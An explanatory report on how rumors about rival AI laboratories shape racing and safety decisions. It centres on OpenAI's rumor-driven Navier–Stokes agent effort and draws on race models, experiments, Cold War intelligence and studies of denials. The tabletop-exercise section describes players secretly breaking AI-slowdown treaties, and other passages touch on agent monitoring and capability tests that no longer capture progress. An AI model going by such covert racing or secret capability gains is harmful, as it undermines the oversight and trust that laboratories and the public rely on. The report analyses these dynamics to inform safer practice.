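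Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's precautions matter too, because a country that falls behind may still test something dangerous. Both countries then spend less on safety, since each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. An unreleased model at a second-place laboratory could also cause an accident, so the estimates in the rumor table are probably too low when the loser cuts back on safety.

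The payoffs are uncertain too. In the race models, everyone knows what winning, losing and disaster are worth, but people in the industry disagree about all three. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) questions whether going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A false rumor that a new AI model is safe could therefore matter as much as one that it is powerful, because it would change what a rival expects to gain by copying the model.

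Most of these models also treat what rivals can observe as fixed. Ding groups the models by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Biais and colleagues (2026) together for this reason. In Ding's own model, a laboratory can choose whether to publish a warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, which would leave more room for rumors and could make the race worse.

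The least secure assumption is that competitors update their beliefs rationally. A laboratory may count five copies of an unconfirmed rumor as five sources, when a careful one would discount the rumor heavily, or it may cut its testing because its staff are afraid of falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines this fear. Even accurate news has uneven effects. In *The Innovation Race* (2025), Cullen, Faia and colleagues told firms how many of their competitors had adopted new technologies. The firms then planned to use more robots, but their plans for AI did not change significantly.

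## What rivals have done on hearing a rumor

The clearest case of an AI laboratory acting on a rumor about a rival came in September 2026, when OpenAI heard that someone had solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It used an unreleased model to work on problems of the same kind, solved one of them within days, and then learned that the rumor was wrong.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

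In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Six were still open in the summer of 2026, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version for a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. In the "forced" version of either problem, an outside force acts on the fluid.

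In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed that the forced Euler equations can develop a singularity. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI, and had a computer-checked proof by August 22. They wanted to write a readable version before publishing. They kept the result secret for the next two weeks, but word of it got out.

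OpenAI describes its response to a rumor in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company heard on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. It had been training a new model since August 28, and the model was already setting records on OpenAI's mathematics tests. OpenAI set the model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other hard questions. It ran copies of the model in groups, as agents that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another.

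About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can develop a singularity without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Its staff used the coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of some 10,000 agents working at once found a solution on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, by proving that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to a singularity. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

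OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, across all the problems. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of the tokens, or $6.5 million at the same prices. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem.

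### What the rumor got wrong

OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on September 6, after it had finished, and offered to announce the results together. It believed that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It learned only then that they had solved forced Euler, which is not a Millennium problem.

The rumor also turned a result by two people on a neighboring problem into a claim that Anthropic had solved at least one Millennium problem. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Altman recalls hearing that "Anthropic's models" had solved one, and the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck recalls hearing that Anthropic had solved two. Buckmaster described the work as a personal collaboration with no agreement behind it. Bubeck wrote that Alpöge's posts on X had led OpenAI to believe it was at least partly an Anthropic project.

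By September 2 the rumor had reached Buckmaster through a colleague, who had heard it secondhand from an analyst in Britain. The next day Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the rumor was probably about him and Alpöge and that people seemed confused about which problem had been solved. He didn't say which one. The mathematician replied that details would help the two sides avoid competing. Naming the Euler equations would have corrected the rumor two days before the agents finished, but it would also have told a much richer competitor which problem to work on.

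The two mathematicians also hurried once they knew the rumor had reached OpenAI, publishing just before midnight on September 7, sooner than they had planned. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop", Quanta Magazine reported. The rush made the papers less readable but not less accurate, since a computer had already checked the proofs, and the mathematicians held back a further result they had not yet verified.

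### How much the rumor caused

OpenAI says both the rumor and the new model's sudden improvement inspired the effort. Altman gave the rumor more weight, saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." A company with such a model would probably have tried it within weeks anyway on famous problems, which are a hard test and a good advertisement. The rumor most likely explains why OpenAI started on September 1, and perhaps why it chose the Millennium problems.

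It is less clear whether the rumor led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The company says it chose that focus because of its agents' success with Euler. But the rumor also led it to believe that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and it does not say when it came to believe this.

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned more than a rumor could tell it. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. OpenAI answered that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Euler proof used an entirely different method from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes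 proof used a similar one. Both sides built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity alone doesn't show that anything leaked. If the drafts did help OpenAI, though, this is partly a case of leaked methods.

A rumor that someone has solved a problem is useful even without a method, because it suggests that the problem can be solved. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumor of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million, and a laboratory gives it a 50 percent chance of success if the rumor is true and 2 percent if it is false. Without the rumor, the attempt is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than $250 million to the company. If the laboratory thinks the rumor is 20 percent likely to be true, the chance of success rises to about 12 percent, and the attempt is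 worthwhile if a solution is worth more than about $43 million.

A weak rumor can therefore justify a cheap experiment, but cutting safety requires much stronger evidence. In the race model, a leading laboratory had reason to cut safety only if it was about 90 percent sure that its rival had caught up.

The Navier–Stokes case shows that a laboratory will spend millions of dollars within days on an unverified story about a competitor. It is not evidence that a rumor made anyone less safe. The effort produced a valid proof, and OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards, including monitoring and isolating the agents. But outsiders have only the company's word for this, and the model had been in training for just four days when the first agents started.

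One case is also weak evidence of how often this happens. Laboratories rarely have a reason to admit that a rumor prompted them to act. OpenAI admitted it while explaining how its work related to someone else's.

### An experiment with two companies in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people react when they can see what a rival is doing. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

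Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe 1.5 steps. If both players chose Unsafe, each immediately earned 2 points, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

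Neither of the experimenters' main predictions came true. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, choosing Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. Players in the 10 percent group, which the experimenters added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

The more interesting results come from analyses the experimenters had not planned. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. More detailed versions of the analysis gave a figure of 1.8 or 1.9. A different analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier overall than others, gave only 1.3, with weaker statistical support. The reaction is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

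The finding in the title has less support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent in one version of the analysis. In another version, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

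Players always saw their rival's true position and last move, so the experiment did not test rumors. If people react to rumors as the players reacted to this information, a story that a rival has skipped its safety tests may do more harm than a story that it is ahead. But the players were strangers competing for a few pounds, while a company's decisions about such risks involve many people. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident with a powerful AI could hurt everyone.

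### What players do in AI race games

The tabletop exercise that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe is closer to the conditions in which rumors spread, because teams can keep a research project or a policy secret from everyone except the facilitator. Most players used this secrecy to deceive one another. A company might sign a treaty against advancing AI capabilities and then continue the research in private. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually broke it.

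Discovering a rival's project could be as dangerous as not knowing about it. In quite a few games, the second-placed side attacked to stop the leader from finishing the most advanced kind of AI. It might have learned of the project through published research or spying. Facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power tended to destabilize a game more than building up military power. They suggested this might be because players could build cyber power in secret, while everyone could see the armies.

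Even when all research was public, the companies "almost always" raced. In almost every game, facilitators offered the team with the most advanced AI the option to delay deployment because of immediate safety concerns, and no team took it.

These findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and kept written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules also made secrecy easy. The games are therefore better evidence of what informed people consider plausible than of how often companies would cheat. They do suggest that publishing everything would not be enough to end a race, because the players competed over what they knew as well as what they suspected.

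### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have made much larger efforts because of mistaken beliefs about a rival. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'" (2022) describes two American examples, the efforts to build the atomic bomb and the intercontinental ballistic missile.

Most of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project, the US program to build an atomic bomb, did so mainly because they feared a Nazi bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash program. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Most of the American spending came after that decision, and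 it reached 0.4 percent of US GDP in 1944.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that the scientists were right to start, given how little they knew, but argues that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources for the rest of the war. That may overestimate how much the truth would have changed. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason, but few of his colleagues did, and the work continued.

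During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. US agencies disagreed about the size and pace of the Soviet program. *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), an internal CIA history, traces their dispute to estimates made in late 1959. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memo, lists the forecasts each agency had made the year before. The last row of the table gives what US intelligence believed once the forecast dates had arrived.

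| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Later estimate | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the 1961 figure and calls it a "sharp downward revision" based on new information. The 1963 figure comes from a later estimate, also published by the State Department. Even 10 to 25 may have been an overestimate. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later wrote that the Soviet Union had exactly four ICBMs in 1961, when the United States had about forty.

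The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, made the highest forecasts. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest and most accurate ones. The analysts had also filled gaps in their evidence with an assumption about Soviet plans. A 1961 document published by the State Department attributes an earlier estimate of 50 to 100 launchers to the belief that the Soviet Union had been deploying its first ICBMs steadily for several years.

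The United States rushed to build ICBMs although it was ahead, which is the situation in which a false rumor did the most harm in the race model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the rush sped up the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

Assuming that every alarm is exaggerated can also be a mistake. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States was underestimating how large Soviet forces would become, even though people had come to believe after the missile gap that it regularly overestimated them.

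### Where companies differ from states

A laboratory can act on a rumor much faster than a government. OpenAI began work on the day it heard the story and finished before it learned the truth. The belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, which gave analysts time to correct it, but by then it had already shaped American plans. A government also has to persuade many people to pay for a crash program, while a few executives can decide to spend several million dollars on computing.

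Hidden AI capabilities are also harder to count than Soviet missiles. Satellites could eventually photograph the launch sites, whereas a photograph of a data center doesn't show what its models can do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites a warning by the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a country can fake an AI advance fairly easily, and that others may then waste great effort trying to match something impossible. OpenAI avoided wasting its effort this way because Navier–Stokes turned out to be within its model's reach.

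Companies have more reason than armies to reveal what they have, because they want customers and credit. They often announce their strongest systems themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, or publish a result within days. Their staff can also ask a rival whether a rumor is true, which Allied physicists could not do in 1942. But competition gives the rival a reason not to answer, as it gave Buckmaster one. He and Alpöge were paying to use the tools of the company they were competing with, which has no real parallel in the Cold War.

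The biggest difference may be what each side expects to lose. American leaders feared defeat or nuclear attack. OpenAI risked losing some prestige if Anthropic solved a famous problem first, and Altman attributed the effort to curiosity. A laboratory that expects the first superintelligence to settle the race for good has much more to lose, and might react to a rumor more as governments did.

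## Whether denials and explanations stop a rumor

OpenAI started work on the Millennium problems the day it heard a false rumor, so a correction a week later would have come too late. Even a prompt correction may fail if it only denies the rumor. Experiments suggest that a denial alone removes only part of the suspicion, while a different explanation for the same event removes much more.

### What a denial leaves behind

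In *Incrimination through Innuendo* (1981), the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had people read newspaper headlines about strangers and then rate the strangers. Some headlines made an accusation, some posed it as a question, some denied it ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"), and some were neutral. The question did nearly as much damage as the accusation. The denial did less, but readers still thought worse of the person than after a neutral headline. Kapferer, a French scholar of rumors, adds that innuendo hurt people even when it came from a source with little credibility.

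Most readers of a headline denying that someone has Mafia ties have never suspected any, so the denial gives them the idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the public has heard a rumor about a laboratory and half of them believe it. After the laboratory denies it to everyone, belief among those who had already heard it falls to 30 percent, but 10 percent of the others start to believe it. The share of believers in the whole public rises from 5 to 12 percent. If 80 percent had already heard the rumor, the same denial would cut that share from 40 to 26 percent. A laboratory therefore has more reason to answer a well-known rumor than an obscure one.

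### An unexplained resignation

People also hold on to a false story because they need some account of what happened. In a well-known type of experiment, participants hear that a warehouse burned down and that someone had carelessly stored flammable chemicals there. They then hear that there were no chemicals. Many accept the correction but still blame the chemicals when asked what caused the fire. They are more likely to give up this explanation if they hear another, such as arson.

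In *Displacing misinformation about events*, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested this with a politician's sudden resignation, which is much like a governance event. In October 2012, 1,000 Americans read short news items about a fictional Alaska state senator, Don Swensen. One group learned only that he had resigned. A second also read hints that a bribery investigation was the reason. A third read the hints, then Swensen's denial and a letter from prosecutors confirming that they were not investigating him. The fourth read all of this and an explanation that he was becoming president of a university and could not say so until his predecessor stepped down.

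The table compares each group with the people who read only about the resignation:

| Measure | Hints | Hints and denial | Hints, denial and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of Swensen (1 to 6) | −0.58 | −0.39 | +0.08 |
| Belief that he took bribes or broke the law (1 to 5) | +0.78 | +0.55 | +0.06 |

The denial came with unusually good evidence but removed less than a third of the added suspicion of lawbreaking, while the explanation removed more than 90 percent. When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the answers to match the national population, the figures were about 22 and 76 percent, so the size of the explanation's advantage is uncertain. People who read the explanation still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" Swensen had resigned because of an investigation.

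This is the best available evidence on how a laboratory should answer rumors about a dismissal, and it supports giving the real reason. In responding to the Q* reports in 2023, OpenAI disputed one detail and gave no other reason for Sam Altman's firing. But Swensen's reason was flattering and easy to state. A board that dismisses its chief executive for lack of trust has a harder task, because its explanation is an accusation he can dispute.

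### Who denies it, and how

Denials can still help. In *Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues ran three laboratory simulations with a rumor about an e-mail virus. Denials with strong arguments and a calming tone somewhat reduced belief and anxiety. The wording and the credibility of the source influenced participants who felt the subject concerned them personally.

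When someone denies a rumor, their perceived honesty seems to matter more than their rank. In Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz's *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, a denial worked better when people thought its source was honest. The source's knowledge and status, which the experimenters combined into one measure, had no overall effect. A chief executive is therefore not automatically the best person to deny a rumor.

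A denial is stronger evidence against a rumor when the laboratory has a record of rarely denying true ones, even if the wording is the same. Suppose a rumor has a 20 percent chance of being true, and two laboratories each deny 80 percent of the false rumors about them. The first also denies 40 percent of the true ones, while the second denies only 4 percent. The chance that the rumor is true falls to about 11 percent after a denial from the first laboratory and to about 1 percent after a denial from the second.

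### What the meta-analyses find

In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020), Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled the results of 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. The remaining influence was small, with a correlation of 0.05 in the direction of the false claim. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

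Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín (2023) reported less encouraging results in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*. Across 205 effects from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, corrections moved beliefs by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.43, so they could not rule out that corrections had no effect on average.

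The two results measure different things and come from different collections of studies, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to expect the same effect from every correction. The conditions that made corrections more or less effective are more useful than the averages. Chan and Albarracín found that detailed corrections worked better. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well after a delay, after people had heard the false claim several times, and when the claim had come from a credible source. All three disadvantages applied to the Q* story by the time OpenAI published an explanation of the firing in March 2024. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the misinformation, which suggests that an employee whose hint started a rumor should be the one to correct it.

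None of the pooled studies tested a rumor about a secret AI model. Participants in such experiments usually learn the truth from the experimenter, but people who read an AI laboratory's denial have to decide whether to believe it.

### Candid information during a merger

A laboratory could also keep people informed while a decision is still unsettled, before rumors spread. The closest real test is *Communication with employees following a merger* (Schweiger and DeNisi, 1991), which studied two plants of an American manufacturer that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", which gave them frank, regular information through a newsletter, a telephone line for questions and meetings with managers, among other means. Employees at the other plant received only limited information.

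Schweiger and DeNisi collected data four times. They found that the preview reduced the merger's harm to employees' attitudes and well-being, and the benefit lasted until the study ended. In some cases, measures returned to about where they had been before the announcement. Communication helped even before managers had good news or knew everything.

With only two plants, the experiment amounts to a single comparison, however many employees answered the questions. A popular manager or a local round of layoffs could have affected one plant and not the other. Collecting data at several points in time reduces this problem but does not remove it. Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004) offer some support in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, a study of an airline takeover. They surveyed pilots three times, with 140 responding to the first survey and 104 to the last, and found that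 communication helped to reduce uncertainty. Nobody assigned the pilots to receive more or less information, so those who felt more secure may have followed it more closely.

The merger study is good evidence for what a laboratory might tell its own staff after a dismissal, but weaker evidence about the public. The employees knew that the merger was real and could soon see whether managers had told them the truth, while people who suspect a hidden breakthrough can rarely check what a laboratory tells them.

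### Scoring what a laboratory says

A laboratory that wants people to believe its denials needs a record they can check. Its public communication is calibrated if the confidence it states matches how often its statements turn out to be true. If it makes 100 statements with 90 percent confidence, about 90 should turn out to be true.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, puts a number on this. For each statement, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the statement came true or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average:

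Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a laboratory makes ten statements at 90 percent confidence and six come true. Each true statement adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.33. At 60 percent confidence, the laboratory would have scored 0.24. At 50 percent, which amounts to claiming no knowledge either way, it would have scored 0.25, still better than its score at 90 percent.

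Exaggeration does not pay under this rule. If a statement really has a probability p of coming true and the laboratory announces f, its expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

which is lowest when f equals p.

A laboratory also gets a better score if it can tell the likelier statements from the less likely ones. Suppose it gives five of the ten statements an 80 percent chance and four of them come true, and it gives the other five a 40 percent chance and two come true. It is as well calibrated as the laboratory that said 60 percent every time, but its score is 0.20 instead of 0.24.

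Ten statements are enough to detect gross overconfidence but little else. A laboratory whose statements made with 90 percent confidence come true 90 percent of the time would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1 percent of the time, but eight or fewer right 26 percent of the time. Eight correct statements are therefore weak evidence either way.

A laboratory could also game the score by publishing only easy predictions, or by rushing a release to meet the date it forecast. Someone outside the company should therefore help choose the questions. Denials such as "we have not built AGI" are the hardest statements to score, because there is no agreed test for AGI and outsiders can't see inside the laboratory. An auditor could check a denial about a specific ability, such as "no model we have trained scores above 50 percent on this test".

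### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Executives may worry that a company that says it is 70 percent sure will look less competent than one that sounds certain. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested a similar worry about official statistics. In four online experiments with 4,249 people, some participants read only a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

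| Pooled effect, in standard deviations | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range therefore reduced trust in the number slightly and trust in its source hardly at all, while the vague sentence reduced both more. In one experiment, which used migration figures, people's opinions on migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure was less certain than readers of the usual version did, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

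In a later survey experiment with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) again found that giving a range with COVID-19 statistics may slightly lower trust in the numbers but does not affect trust in their source. These averages may hide differences between people. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite.

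The experiments suggest that laboratories should state their uncertainty in numbers. Saying "We think there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that this model can do X" will probably reduce trust less than saying "there is some uncertainty about what this model can do". But a laboratory has far more at stake in what people believe about its models than statisticians have in a particular unemployment figure. Readers may be less forgiving of a range if they suspect the company of using it to avoid an answer. The experiments also give no reason to expect that admitting uncertainty will increase trust, at least the first time.

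### Altman's "100x" post

On January 20, 2025, Altman tried to calm a rumor that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. "Twitter hype is out of control again," he wrote. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He promised some "very cool stuff" and told followers to cut their expectations "100x".

He and his staff had helped create those expectations. Earlier that month he had posted a six-word story: "Near the singularity; unclear which side." The singularity is the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. He had also written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Nolan reported that fans read employees' teasers as a sign that the company had already built it. The writer Gwern Branwen noticed how optimistic the staff had become and suggested that OpenAI might have "broken out" and be close to AI that improves itself. On January 17, the OpenAI researcher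 Noam Brown complained of "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems were still unsolved.

Brown's post did not end the speculation. On Sunday, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would soon announce a breakthrough in "Ph.D.-level super-agents". It added that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on January 30. But OpenAI had publicly announced the meeting when it published a plan for the US AI economy, according to The Decoder.

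In his post the next day, Altman denied that OpenAI had built AGI or would deploy it in February. He did not mention the agents, the briefing or Branwen's theory that a breakthrough was close, which could be true without a finished AGI. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports asking OpenAI whether it was the company with the super-agents and receiving no answer.

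OpenAI's releases soon revealed much of what Altman had left out. On January 23 the company released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for a person. At the briefing, Altman demonstrated agent technology due for release that quarter, according to The New American's *The AI Deep State?*, which relied on an Axios report. On February 2 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The rumors were therefore right about new agents but wrong about a finished AGI.

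Both of Altman's specific denials were accurate, as far as anyone can tell. They would get a good Brier score, but he deserves little credit for them because almost any careful observer would have predicted that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month. "100x" can't be scored because it might mean that a 50 percent chance of AGI should become 0.5 percent, or that the new product would be less impressive than people hoped.

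This one case cannot show whether the post calmed anyone. Executives tend to answer a rumor at its peak, and most rumors fade after that anyway. Suppose people write 1,000 posts a day about a rumor at its peak and 550 two days after a denial. If similar rumors without a denial fall to 600 over the same time, the denial accounts for only 50 of the 450-post drop.

Other news also competed for attention. Altman posted on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, which was also the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that soon dominated discussion of AI. OpenAI was also facing criticism over FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems on which its o3 model had scored about 25 percent when earlier models had scored less than 2. Meyer reported that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to many of the problems, and that the contributing mathematicians had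 not known OpenAI was involved. This may have made some people less willing to believe any denial from Altman.

An experiment like the one on Swensen's resignation could separate these influences. Researchers could show randomly chosen people the Axios report alone, the report with Altman's post, or the report with a plain explanation that the briefing would demonstrate an agent planned for release that quarter. If the earlier results carry over, the explanation would counter the rumor best. OpenAI may have preferred to save its product announcement for later.

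### When a public statement can mislead

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that even an honest statement might do harm if people rely on it too much. Economists usually discuss the paper in connection with central banks. In its model, each person wants to be close to both the truth and what everyone else does. An investor, for example, cares what an AI company is worth and what other investors will pay for it. Everyone hears the same public statement, so it helps each person predict what others will do as well as judge the truth.

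Let α be the precision of the public statement and β the precision of each person's private information. Precision is 1 divided by the average squared error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching one another. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public statement a weight of α / (α + β). In the model, people give it

α / [α + β(1 − r)],

which is larger whenever r is above 0. Here are the results when β is 1 and r is 0.75:

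| Precision of the statement (α) | Best weight for accuracy | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | – | – | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A poor statement therefore leaves people further from the truth than silence would. Each person in the model acts reasonably, because they gain by moving toward the crowd, but those gains cancel out across the group and the shared error remains.

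Lars Svensson, another economist, replied in 2006 that the model actually supports openness in most cases. Making a statement slightly more precise does harm only if r is above one half and private information is more than eight times as precise as the statement. And compared with silence, a statement helps whenever

α / β > 2r − 1.

Since r is less than 1, any statement at least as precise as people's private information passes this test. Svensson thought central banks would easily meet that standard.

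An AI laboratory should also meet this condition when it reports on its own models, because it has run the tests and outsiders haven't. It may not meet the condition when it predicts when AGI will arrive or describes what a rival has built. Morris and Shin's argument applies best to public signals like Altman's story about the singularity, which everyone saw and which contained very little information.

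The objection also depends on the audience. Traders and people who follow the crowd online have a high r. A rival laboratory deciding how carefully to test its next model has more reason to care about the truth, and if its r is one half or less, any honest statement is better for it than silence. But the model assumes that people know how reliable a statement is. A rival that mistook a vague boast for a precise report could still make a worse decision than if it had heard nothing. This gives laboratories another reason to state how confident they are and let others track how accurate their statements prove to be.

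## What regular disclosure does to speculation and to rivals

A laboratory that answers rumors one at a time usually answers late. It could instead publish information about its unreleased models regularly, whether or not anyone has asked. Anthropic and OpenAI both did some of this in 2026. Their disclosures settled a few questions and prompted new guesses, and also gave competitors information the laboratories could have kept secret.

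### The Mythos warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. It published summaries of the model's test scores but shared details of unpatched flaws only through coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw are told first.

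Those people could check the warning, because a programmer who receives a report of a flaw can see whether the flaw is real. Most other outsiders could not run Mythos or repeat its tests, and they had to take Anthropic's word on why it was so strong. According to *Section 2*, a third-party digest of the model's safety evaluations, Anthropic credited the above-trend gains to human research rather than to AI speeding up AI research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

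Ding notes that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview. As a competitor, he had reason to say so, but the charge has some basis, since a model that is dangerously good at finding flaws in code is probably good at writing code too. But four months later, Altman's own company delayed a model over the same kind of risk.

Shortly after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work. The program had been running since February, and Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders more access is also different from rushing out a new model. The Mythos case therefore doesn't establish that a warning led a rival to race, whereas OpenAI admits it acted on the Navier–Stokes rumor.

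### Model 2 and its missing measurements

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 14, 2026, revealed Model 2, the internal model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5. Axios reported that staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic also admitted that it was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, a better model can't score much higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, has the same problem with public models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

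The scores that Anthropic did publish were mixed. In the report, Mowshowitz found Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A reader could argue either that Model 2 was barely ahead or that it was a clear advance in the work that matters most.

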